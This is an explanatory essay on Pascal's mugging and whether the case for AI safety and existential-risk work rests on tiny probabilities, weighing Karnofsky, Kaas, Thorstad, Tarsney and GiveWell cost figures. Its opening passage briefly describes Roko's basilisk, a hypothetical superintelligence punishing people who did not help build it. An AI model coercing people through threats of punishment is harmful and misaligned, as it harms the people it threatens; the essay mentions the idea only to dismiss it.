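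The possibilities do seem to cancel out in one argument about AI. In 2010 Roko, a user of the online forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to build it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk. Like Pascal's wager, it is an argument for changing your life now to escape a terrible punishment from a being you can't observe. Nobody has any evidence that such an AI is more likely than one that punishes the people who did help. The basilisk is also a poor example of what AI safety advocates believe, since it implies that people should build a superintelligence sooner.

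## Can claims of huge stakes be used to exploit people who worry about AI?

Bostrom's mugger says he has magic powers, which makes him easy to laugh at. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) relies instead on published research about how long humanity could last, which some advocates of AI safety also rely on.

### The price of a pint

In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that humanity will soon die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The descendant maximises expected value and cares as much about future people as about present ones. The stranger hands him papers by Bostrom and others. He checks online that they are genuine and, based on them, accepts Bostrom's figure of ten quadrillion (10^16) future lives on Earth.

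The stranger then explains the danger. A secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines, and it has nearly finished the one the world will need, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plot a credence of 1 in a billion. If the plot is real, he thinks there is a 1 in a million chance that the rest of the story is true as well. His credence in the whole story is therefore 1 in a quadrillion, and the expected number of lives saved is

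10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10

Pascal objects that humanity would still have a 99% chance of dying out later for some other reason. This divides the result by 100, so the pint saves a tenth of a life. If a life lasts 20,000 days, that is 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger says 200, which seems to be a slip.) Either is worth far more than £2, so Pascal buys the drink.

This Pascal avoids the mistake Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet by making, because he knows how many lives are at stake before he states his credences, and the stranger doesn't raise the number afterwards. But he has to assign a probability to a ridiculous story, and nobody has much feel for the difference between 1 in 10^15 and 1 in 10^21. At 1 in 10^21, the pint would be worth only about three minutes of life, but the stranger could then have cited Bostrom's larger figure of 10^52.

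Once the stranger has his drink, he warns Pascal that he will now be mugged every waking moment, because everything Pascal does has some chance of destroying humanity. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop. Its bright orange packaging might irritate a politician, who might then do something rash. Pascal hopes the two stories cancel out.

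The stranger answers that the two routes' effects on the risk of extinction are unlikely to cancel out exactly. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 1 in 10^16 in that risk matters as much as one person's life, so it outweighs the price of the groceries. Pascal will have to think about extinction before every decision, and may even have to commit murder if the calculation favors it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who maximises expected value and includes a vast future in the calculation, but it isn't exploitation, because nobody chose the numbers to send Pascal to the wrong shop or gains when he goes there.

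### What a swindler needs

Russell (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. In his sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend warns Pascal that a gang is playing the mugger's trick on expected value maximisers. The friend contrasts the gang with well-meaning people who have to choose between providing nets that prevent fever and trying to build machines that might help far more people. These people may get the probability badly wrong, but they are honestly trying to work out how much good they can do.

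A swindler who wants to profit from huge stakes needs three things:

- He can decide how much is at stake.
- His listener has no evidence except his word.
- He gets more by claiming more.

The present-lives argument makes the first of these difficult, because only about eight billion people are alive. If Balfour's Pascal counted only them, then at a credence of 1 in a quadrillion the pint would save an expected 0.000008 lives, or about four hours of one person's life. If bed nets save a life for about $4,000, the same £2, or roughly $2.50, buys about twelve days of life. Pascal should therefore refuse and give the money to the bed net charity. The stranger can't change this by promising to save more people, because the calculation already includes everyone alive.

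The cap gives only partial protection, because a claimant can still exaggerate how much difference their work would make. Suppose a think tank says that its next project will cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, then raises the figure to 1 in 1,000 when donors hesitate. A donor who gives both claims the same credence will think the second offer is 10,000 times better, which is the mistake the fake vaccine charity relied on. The think tank can't claim to save more than eight billion lives, but the donor may have given away all her money well before its claims get that high, so she needs some evidence of what the project would achieve.

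The astronomical-stakes argument has no such cap. Someone who can't raise enough money with 10^16 future lives can switch to 10^52, although other people can criticise the assumptions about physics and technology behind these estimates. The larger number also doesn't easily give him an advantage over rival charities. If a donor raises her estimate of future people from 10^16 to 10^20, his charity looks 10,000 times better, but so does every other charity that protects the same future. She still has to ask which one would reduce the risk most. Balfour's Pascal never makes this comparison. If his £2 had even a 1 in a trillion chance of making the difference at a laboratory that definitely makes vaccines, it would do a thousand times more good there than in the pub.

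So a single swindler would struggle against a donor who compares her options. Claiming larger stakes is more useful when existential risk charities as a group compete with poverty relief, because it makes all of them look better. This was Matthews's concern in 2015. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on the argument that a tiny chance of success is enough, and doesn't use it very often.

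The cannot-rule-it-out argument is easier to abuse, as Price admits, because a claimant can meet its standard by describing a worse disaster. The listener's lack of evidence even helps the claimant, since nobody has ruled out what he describes. But the argument supports only giving the claim serious attention, which often takes little effort. Balfour's Pascal, for example, could have phoned the brewery. Using the argument to get a few hours of an expert's time does little harm, but using it to get $10 million without further evidence is a mugging.

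### Why a bigger claim can be worth less

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a defence that removes the reward for exaggerating. He had met numerous people who argued that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best ones, because any imaginable probability of success would be enough. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) points out that donors who think this way give charities an incentive to announce that they work on whatever has the highest estimated value, and then to keep quiet about the details.

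Karnofsky uses restaurant reviews as his model. A new restaurant has three reviews, all with five stars, and an older one has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. He borrows a formula from a beer-rating website, which gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70, because three good reviews aren't enough to show that a place is much better than average.

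He applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action does. Suppose your experience suggests that the value of actions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average action then scores 0, and only about 16% of actions score above 1. Now somebody estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in such estimates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives

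adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is precise, s is close to 0 and the adjusted value is close to X. If the estimate is rough, the adjusted value is close to 0, which is what you would have expected without the estimate.

Karnofsky assumes that the error in a back-of-the-envelope estimate grows in proportion to the estimate. If the error is half the size of X, the formula becomes

adjusted value = X / (1 + X²/4)

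This peaks at 1 when X is 2 and falls to about 0.38 when X is 10. In the main version of his model, the error is as large as X, so the adjusted value starts to fall sooner. In a comment on a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow so fast and suggested half of X or the square root of X as alternatives. The table compares all three.

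| Estimate (X) | Adjusted value if the error is X | If the error is X/2 | If the error is √X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

In the two middle columns, a mugger who raises his claim from 2 to 100 makes his offer much less attractive. With Ord's square root, he gains a little each time he raises the claim, but the adjusted value never reaches 1. All three adjustments do better than the common response of assuming that the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless. That response leaves an expected value of 0.0001 × X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X.

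Independent evidence can raise the adjusted value of a large estimate. If four independent estimates all equal X, and each has an error as large as X, their average has an error of X/2. When X is 10, this raises the adjusted value from 0.10 to 0.38, and a hundred such estimates would raise it to 5. Karnofsky warns that different formal estimates often share data and assumptions, so they may add less than they seem to. He prefers to look at a charity from several angles and check whether its story matches reality.

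### Does the adjustment defeat work on existential risk?

Kaas (2013) replies in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that Karnofsky's model gets its result by assuming almost from the start that very effective charities don't exist. On a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10^22 times less likely than the average, and hardly any evidence can overcome odds that low.

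Steven Kaas draws on an objection that Carl Shulman made to the follow-up post. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Someone with a normal prior would have to call this a mistake or a hoax, however good the evidence was. Shulman also jokes that the normal prior implies humanity is doomed. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, some ways of protecting it, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely effective, but the prior rules out any charity being that effective. His serious point is that it would be very strange if we could learn that humanity is doomed from the ordinary results of charities.

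Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved, but he thought his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior on which the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. This is much like the condition that protects Pascal from muggers. Kaas's best argument is that a prior can meet this condition and still leave existential risk charities with a good chance.

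In his example, every charity saves at least ten lives per million dollars. One in 1,000 saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A mugger who makes his claim a hundred times larger becomes a thousand times less credible, so he loses by exaggerating. But donors don't need to be anywhere near certain of an existential risk charity's claim to save 100,000 lives per million dollars. If they could narrow the field to a hundred charities, one of which does save that many, choosing from the list at random would do as much good on average as giving to an aid charity that saves 1,000. Kaas thinks ordinary research could narrow the field that far, because most of the million charities are obviously not contenders.

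Kaas also needs an estimate of what AI safety work achieves. He uses one from a conference talk by Anna Salamon, who estimated that it saves eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. He reckons that aid charities saved a life for about $1,000. Aid would then be the better choice only for someone who gives Salamon's estimate less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas accepts that people could quibble with the estimate and cut it by a few orders of magnitude. But it is the kind of rough calculation that Karnofsky warned about, and the claim that it deserves a credence above 1 in 10,000 needs separate support.

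The two positions are closer than they look. Kaas thinks that before supporting a charity that claims huge stakes, donors should compare it with others and check that it isn't doing harm, and that they should expect organisations to overrate their own work. He also noted in the comments that Karnofsky had explicitly rejected only arguments of the form "if there's even a chance". Karnofsky's adjustment is a good reason to ignore the stranger in the pub, but not a charity with solid evidence that it reduces a serious risk.

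Correcting for error also has limits outside the case of charities. Russell's Pascal expects to meet two kinds of mugger, who have a 1 in 10^16 and a 1 in 10^20 chance of being honest. He cannot tell them apart, so whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 1 in 2 × 10^16. Suppose each mugger promises enough happy days to give Pascal a 50% profit according to his guess. If he guesses the higher chance, the offer is worth only three quarters of his wallet, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore pay only the muggers who seem less honest to him.

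Russell's more realistic model shows how honest people can overestimate small probabilities too. Someone who is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low will overestimate on average, because the high guesses are wrong by more. With Russell's figures, Pascal should divide an estimate of 1 in 10^12 by 225, which protects him from a mugger who offers a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one.

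### Who gains from the warning?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization that depends on donations, funded Kaas's reply. One reader asked whether MIRI had told him to rebut Karnofsky. Kaas said the project began as a summary of the existing objections, or of whichever responses he found accurate. Another reader suspected that GiveWell had its own reason not to recommend MIRI, since doing so might put off mainstream donors. Readers can check whether a normal prior is reasonable by looking at what it implies about vaccines, and neither suspicion helps them do that.

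People are more often suspicious of AI companies. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) lists several ways they could profit from frightening people. Governments might respond with regulations that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. Talk of extinction can distract people from harms that are already happening, such as privacy violations and the exploitation of workers. Such talk is also good advertising, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone sounds powerful enough to replace a company's staff.

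LaBossiere suspects that the warnings are a rhetorical move, but he doesn't conclude that they are false. The people who give them might be lying, right, or sincerely mistaken, and he points out that even a liar could turn out to be right about the danger.

A speaker's motive affects how far you should trust his word, so it matters most when his word is all you have. A roofer who says your roof leaks wants your money, but you can check the attic for damp patches. Even if Balfour's stranger sincerely believed in his brewery, buying the pint would be no better an idea. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. If its maker would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing the warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If an engineer would risk her job to speak out 50% of the time when the danger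 is real and 1% of the time when it isn't, hearing from her should raise your estimate from 10% to about 85%. A record of what the system did in tests could persuade you regardless of who published it, provided you could check that it was genuine and complete.

The warnings are also an odd sort of mugging, because heeding them could mean closing the companies down. LaBossiere compares the companies to a neighbour who says his home project might blow up and kill the whole neighbourhood. The other residents should stop him if he is right, or if he might be right and they can't tell. A company benefits from its warning only if the response suits it. Regulators who suspect its motives can choose measures that don't favour it over smaller rivals, such as a limit on the most powerful systems, which few small companies could build anyway.

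### Promises of a wonderful future

People can use claims of huge stakes to sell AI as well as to warn against it. Nick Szabo, quoted in *Beware Pascal's Scams*, uses "Pascal's scams" for movements that ask people to "hope for or worry about" very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. The New Republic observes that the heads of AI companies sometimes describe their products as something close to divine that will bring "amazing abundance", in Elon Musk's words, and at other times as something that could end the world.

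AI companies' promises can fit the pattern of a mugging better than the present-lives argument does. If investors doubt that a chatbot will ever repay $100 billion, its maker can also promise a cure for cancer, then an end to ageing, then a civilisation that spans the galaxy. The maker chooses the prize, nobody can inspect it in advance, and a bigger prize justifies a bigger investment. Doctorow complained about this pattern when he asked why the believers would stop at one sun. The pattern doesn't fit every claim about the benefits of AI. If a company says that its software saves programmers an hour a day, customers can check by timing their programmers' work.

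People sometimes use these promises to argue that AI can't wait. If only people now alive count, there is a limit to what such a promise can justify. Even if AI were certain to end all deaths, rather than prevent the 1% assumed earlier, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Counting the whole future makes the case for haste much weaker. Kaas cites an estimate by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that each year of delay in settling space would put about one of 6.3 billion galaxies permanently out of reach. On that estimate, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 6.3 billion. Promising more people in each galaxy doesn't change this threshold, because it increases the losses from extinction and from delay by the same factor. The companies can still argue that a delay would let somebody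 less careful build the technology first. That argument depends on whether delay raises or lowers the risk, which they can't establish by promising more galaxies.

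## Does the case for AI safety work depend on tiny probabilities?

Even if a donor has checked that nobody is cheating her, she may still be betting on a tiny chance. Critics who raise the fanaticism objection suspect that AI safety work looks worthwhile only because its supporters let a tiny probability of a vast benefit outweigh good they could almost certainly do elsewhere.

Supporters usually answer that the baseline risk isn't tiny. For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody put the chance at 1 in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) and justified the work by the number of people who might live in the future. Brennan compares acting on a 10% chance to visiting a library that gives away ice cream one day a week when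 you've forgotten which day. You might drop in to check, and nobody would accuse you of falling for Pascal's wager.

Brennan doesn't accept the 10% figure, partly because people who conclude that extinction is imminent are more likely than others to take jobs trying to prevent it. If forced to choose a number, Brennan would say perhaps 1%. But people deal with 1% chances all the time too. For example, the chance that somebody has red hair is roughly 1%.

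This is a good answer to the charge that people in the field are worried about a remote danger, but it doesn't show how much any of them can do about it. In a comment on Brennan's essay, a reader who works in AI safety suggested that the better version of the charge is that a typical person's influence on the risk is vanishingly small, even if the risk itself isn't small.

### God's coin

A thought experiment from April 2026 separates the two probabilities. Everyone knows that God will toss a fair coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everybody goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everybody goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads and will do it in exchange for your wallet.

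Suppose you give his claim a credence of 1 in a quadrillion, and ten quadrillion people are waiting for the result. They have a 50% chance of going to heaven anyway, so handing over your wallet sends five extra people there in expectation. You tell the stranger that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a probability of 50%.

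Few people would hand over a wallet because of that reply, since the baseline risk is 50% but the chance that handing it over makes a difference is only 1 in 2 quadrillion. Advocates of AI safety work make the stranger's mistake when they answer doubts about how much difference the work makes by repeating that the baseline risk is high.

The story is also awkward for people who reject fanaticism by ignoring unlikely outcomes. Heaven and hell are both likely here, so leaving out the best and worst 0.01% of possibilities doesn't change the verdict that you should pay. Ignoring small differences in probability would let you keep your wallet, but it can lead to circular preferences, as with Tarsney's wheel. An easier reply is that the stranger's word is no evidence at all and that your credence of 1 in a quadrillion was a guess.

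### Who has to make the difference?

Some readers of the story replied that the argument is usually about what a government or the whole world should do. A government can pass laws, fund research and negotiate treaties. If the risk is high, it is reasonable to think a government could reduce it by a worthwhile amount, and critics often grant this. The case for an individual changing careers needs a different and much more doubtful premise, that a high risk gives *that person* a good chance of preventing the catastrophe. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, a space agency would have plenty to do, but most people could do nothing to stop it.

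The baseline risk still matters to individuals because it limits how much any of them can reduce it. Nobody can cut a 1% risk by more than one percentage point.

A more hopeful reply is that ordinary people have more influence than they think. Most readers of AI safety forums are perhaps four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company, and some politicians will meet almost anyone who asks. But people who want AI companies to go faster have the same access, and being able to meet a president doesn't show how likely he is to change his mind. The chance of making a difference may well be far better than 1 in a quadrillion, but we can't work out how much better from this argument.

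### What can one career achieve?

An effective altruist used three deliberately simple models to try to estimate how much one person's AI safety work reduces the probability of existential catastrophe. All three models assume a baseline risk above 20%. They express the reduction in "microdooms", where one microdoom is a drop of 1 in a million in that probability.

| Model | Assumed effect of the field | Effect of one person |
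|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 in a million for the next person to join |
| Unequal talent | The present 350 people cut it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 286 in a million on average, but 31 for the person in the middle |
| Straight line | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people would cut it by 10 points | 10 in a million for each new person |

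The first model has become a common source for the claim that a career in AI safety cuts the risk by about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. Its result is close to Wiblin's 2015 estimate of about 1 in 17,000. But this agreement is weak evidence, because both calculations assume how much a large effort can reduce the risk and then divide that reduction among the people involved.

The figure also can't hold for everybody. If 10,000 people each cut the risk by 50 in a million, together they would cut it by 50 percentage points. That is more than the 20 points that the model allows for 100,000 people. The model avoids the contradiction because each doubling of the workforce cuts the risk by the same amount, about 1.2 points. The next person to join 350 others therefore does much more than the next person to join 10,000. The formula behind the 49 is

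cut in risk with n people = 20 × ln n / ln 100,000 percentage points

where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 10,000 people to the original 350 cuts the risk by about 5.9 points, or roughly 6 in a million each. By then, the next person adds less than 2 in a million. Anybody who quotes the 50 should check how many people now work in the field, since ten times as many people means a tenth of the effect.

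The formula also implies that the first 350 people had already cut the risk by about ten points, which a sceptic will find hard to believe. Much research has little influence, and some of it only produces results that others would have found a year later. Some work may raise the risk. If the field achieves a thousandth of what the model assumes, a new member's contribution falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million. The sceptic and the advocate disagree about the field's total effect, which the arithmetic for one career can't settle.

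### Is 1 in 20,000 tiny?

People often take precautions against risks much less likely than this. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and hardly any of these failures cause a fatal crash. Yet pilots practise flying with a dead engine and plan before each take-off what they would do if one failed. Most pilots will never need the plan on a real flight, and a flight without one would almost certainly land safely, but passengers still want the pilot to make one. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to wipe out humanity, although the probability of such an impact is only about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century.

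These examples suggest that a chance of 1 in a million is not too small to act on. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* is more cautious, arguing that people who dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a mugging should seriously reconsider how they make decisions. This doesn't mean that smaller risks are negligible. If it did, and the same threshold applied to the difference a career makes, a career that makes a 1 in 20,000 difference would fall below it.

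Voting is a closer comparison because a voter, too, adds a little to a large effort. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly 1/n to 10/n, depending on how close the race is. In a close race with 100 million voters, that is about 1 in 10 million. If the better candidate would do $100 worth of good for each of 300 million people, a vote is worth $3,000 to the country but only a thousandth of a cent to the voter alone.

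Someone who ignores every difference in probability below 1 in a million can't use this reasoning to justify voting, though there may be other reasons to vote. But voters can use polls and past results to estimate how close a race will be, and they know how a single vote changes the count. The career estimate of 1 in 20,000 has no such support, so being larger than the voting estimate of 1 in 10 million doesn't make it more trustworthy.

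In one forum exchange, a commenter said that even a 50-in-a-million chance seemed Pascalian to them if pursuing it required a whole career. They wouldn't devote their life to a religion on those odds, even for infinite bliss, and a life spent entirely on nuclear policy seemed Pascalian to them too. But they saw nothing wrong with voting, which takes half an hour rather than the forty years of a career, or with working on nuclear policy among other things.

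Many people will share this feeling, and they are entitled to want a life that achieves something they can see. But the objection doesn't seem to be about how small the probability is. Suppose forty people each give one year to AI safety and together do the work of one forty-year career. Each of them has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of making the difference, compared with 1 in 20,000 for the person who gives a whole career. The commenter should still find this arrangement more acceptable, because none of the forty has staked a whole life on the result, even though the two arrangements are equally good for everyone else.

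### Small contributions to a large effort

Ignoring small chances has a worse consequence when many people do it. In the town behind the old levee, each volunteer with sandbags lowers the risk of a flood by 1 in 10,000. If 500 volunteers are available and their contributions add up, together they would cut the risk from 10% to 5% and save 500 lives in expectation. But if every volunteer ignores differences below 1 in 1,000, they all stay home.

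The town council, applying the same threshold to the whole plan, would see a difference of five percentage points and tell everybody to fill sandbags. So the rule gives opposite answers to the council and to each volunteer. Counting the volunteers' efforts together would fix this, but it raises the same grouping problem as the risky daily shortcut. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes the same complaint about AI, arguing that it can't be right that nobody should work on an important problem because each person's chance of solving it is low.

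This argument doesn't justify acting on every small chance. If fixing God's coin really took a quadrillion wallets, and each one made heads more likely by the same amount, your wallet would make a difference of 1 in 2 quadrillion, but it would be absurd for everyone to refuse and risk hell over some pocket money. In the original story, the difference is equally small because the stranger is almost certainly lying, and if he is, a quadrillion wallets will do no more good than one.

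Critics of AI safety work need to say why they think one person's chance of making a difference is small. If the reason is that thousands of people share the work, the small chance is no more suspicious than the chance that one volunteer's sandbag stops a flood. But if the whole field will probably achieve nothing, adding more people won't help.

Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He says he does not rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a large impact to argue for reducing existential risk. Because AI, biotechnology and several other powerful technologies are on the way, he thinks anyone whose plan has only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate should be able to find one with a better chance. He applies this test to large projects rather than to each dollar given to them. A single dollar can only slightly raise a large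 project's chance of success, and he sees nothing wrong with that. It would be Pascal's wager only if the project as a whole were very unlikely to succeed and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives.

This is a sensible way to choose between projects that protect the same future, but it assumes that one of them has a decent chance of success. It doesn't help a donor decide what to do if every such project is very unlikely to succeed and she could buy bed nets instead.

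### Matching the best charities

That donor needs to know what her money would achieve elsewhere. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 for encouraging childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. If $5,000 saves a life, $1 billion saves 200,000. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction saves as many if it makes a difference of

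200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025

which is 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. At the cheapest price, $3,500, the difference would have to be about 0.0036 points.

The next table shows the value of smaller and larger differences, counting only people alive now. The last column shows how much the work could cost before the same money would do more good by saving lives at $5,000 each.

| Difference made | Expected lives saved | Highest cost that matches $5,000 per life |
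|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100,000 | 400,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $40 million |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $4,000 |

Suppose a forty-year career in AI safety costs $250,000 a year in salary, office space and computing, or $10 million in all. To match the charities, it would need to cut the risk by 1 in 4 million. The career would still match them if the forum's figure of 50 in a million were 200 times too high. Somebody who ignores every difference in probability below 1 in a million would turn down a career that cuts the risk by 1 in 2 million, although it would save 4,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as the charities could save with the money. Accepting that career doesn't require fanaticism, because the same person could still refuse odds of 1 in a trillion, however high the stakes.

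We can also apply the test to the whole field, which avoids the tiny numbers. Ten thousand such careers would cost $100 billion, and to match the charities they would together have to cut the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. That is a fortieth of the risk if the baseline is 10%, but about two thirds of it if the baseline is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure in the 2022 tournament. People who accept the lower figure have a good reason, independent of any Pascalian objection, to doubt that so large a field would be worth its cost.

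Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on what the money would otherwise do. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would prevent at least five million expected deaths worldwide if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That comes to at most $80,000 per life, far less than the $7 million an American agency will pay, but up to sixteen times the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell's charities need. But those charities could never spend $400 billion at their current cost per life, because they would have to save 80 million people, and malaria kills about 600,000 a year.

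### A dangerous century and a long future

If AI safety work fails this test, its supporters can add future people to the calculation. But the more dangerous they think the world is, the shorter the future they should expect. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk usually weakens the case for reducing it. The paper defends this claim across a range of assumptions, as did his earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

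In the simplest version of the reasoning, every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century secures an average of five centuries of human life, this one and four more. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth a hundredth of five centuries. If eight billion people live in each century, that is 400 million lives, five times as many as when we count only people alive now. If the risk were only 1% per century, survival would secure an average of a hundred centuries, and the same one-point cut would be worth eight billion lives.

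The pessimist may find it easier to cut the risk by a whole percentage point, because there is more of it to remove. But in this model, even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, however high the risk was to begin with. That is a great deal, but far less than 10^16 lives. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad thinks that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so.

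Pessimists can avoid this result by arguing that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". On this view, the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if we survive the next century or so, perhaps because people will have learned to control dangerous technologies. Thorstad doubts this view, but grants in a reply to a reader that, on many assumptions, even a 1 in a million chance that a strong version of it is true would give reducing the risk astronomical value.

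How much this concession matters depends on the size of the future. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives on Earth, a 1 in a million chance adds ten billion expected lives, which only slightly more than doubles the number at stake today. With 10^27 lives across the solar system, it adds 10^21. The argument becomes overwhelming again, but almost all of its force now comes from a possibility that the pessimist gives a 1 in a million chance. That chance still has to be multiplied by the chance that the work makes any difference.

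Thorstad calls one of his responses "shedding zeroes", in contrast to objections that try to defeat longtermism with a single argument. According to the forum post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues in another paper that leading models omit morally relevant considerations and inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. Correcting these models could be enough to stop the future from outweighing everything else, but an estimate of 10^21 expected lives would need a very large reduction.

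### How far does the argument for future people hold?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways a philanthropist could spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he assumes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, for example by supporting research on new pathogens.

To estimate the least that the other grant could achieve, Tarsney imagines everybody working for the next thousand years on nothing but humanity's survival. He thinks it is very safe to assume that this would raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working ordinary hours for a thousand years would do 10^16 hours of work. One million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so its share of the one point is

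0.01 × (2 × 10^-12) = 2 × 10^-14

or 1 in 50 trillion. He regards this figure as far too pessimistic, since the first efforts usually achieve the most and the world has barely begun. Another estimate he cites is that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $1 million would reduce it by 1 in 10 million. The two figures differ by a factor of five million.

With the lower figure, the philanthropist would save 0.00016 of a present life, or about three days, even if all the reduction came soon enough to help people alive now. GiveWell's charities could save about 200 people with the same money. The case for existential risk work then depends entirely on the future, and on how long the benefit lasts. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway. Our survival would also matter less if another intelligent species would eventually take our place, which might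 happen if humanity died out.

Tarsney calculates how rare such events have to be for the grant to do more good than the health programme. If humanity stays on Earth with about its present population, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years. If it spreads through space, once every 7,400 years is rare enough, because the number of people grows so quickly. He finds the first condition extremely demanding and the second plausible but not obvious.

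But nobody knows which of these futures will happen, and an expected value maximiser has to include them all. Tarsney gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that such events will happen no more than once in a million years. Even these figures, which he considers cautious, make the grant at least 47 times as good as the health programme. Adding a 1 in a million chance that people will surround stars with computers that run happy minds makes the grant more than 100 billion times as good.

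One of the paper's reviewers thought the chance of those computers might be as low as 1 in 10^1000, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits he can't prove it from the evidence.

Expected value maximisers can therefore remain longtermists, but their choices may depend on tiny probabilities. Tarsney suggests measuring this dependence by ignoring the best and worst outcomes, a little at a time, until the verdict changes. On the pessimistic figures, the advantage of the grant could disappear once we ignore a probability of about 1 in 10^18 or even less. Somebody who thinks that $1 million cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million, and that a vast and stable future is fairly likely, might have to ignore 1 in 100 million or more before the advantage disappeared. Tarsney says not to take these numbers too literally, but he thinks there are reasonable grounds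 to worry that the case for longtermism requires fanaticism.

Tarsney's own alternative to fanaticism also leaves the question open. It lets people ignore a long shot unless uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes it stochastically dominant. He thinks this uncertainty is probably wide enough that the philanthropist must reduce existential risk when doing so has the higher expected value. But other reasonable estimates give the opposite answer, so he calls such cases borderline.

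A donor who accepts his more hopeful figure may not need to count future lives to justify giving. If $1 million cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it saves an expected 800 people alive now, four times as many as the health charities would. She would need to count future people mainly to argue that existential risk outranks every other cause by a huge margin. A donor who accepts 1 in 50 trillion does need to count them, so her argument depends on the extremely small probabilities that critics object to.

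Between these two cases, a fairly modest future can be enough for reducing risk to save more lives than the charities. Tarsney also cites figures for engineered pandemics that imply $1 million could change the probability of catastrophe by up to 8 in 10 billion. That would save about six people alive now, too few to match the charities. Counting future people raises the figure to 32 lives if each later century carries a 20% risk, still too few. If the risk is 1% per century, the figure is 640, more than three times what the charities would save, even without assuming space travel or digital minds. The donor still has to accept a probability difference of 8 in 10 billion, but she doesn't have to multiply it by a further remote chance that the future will be astronomically large.
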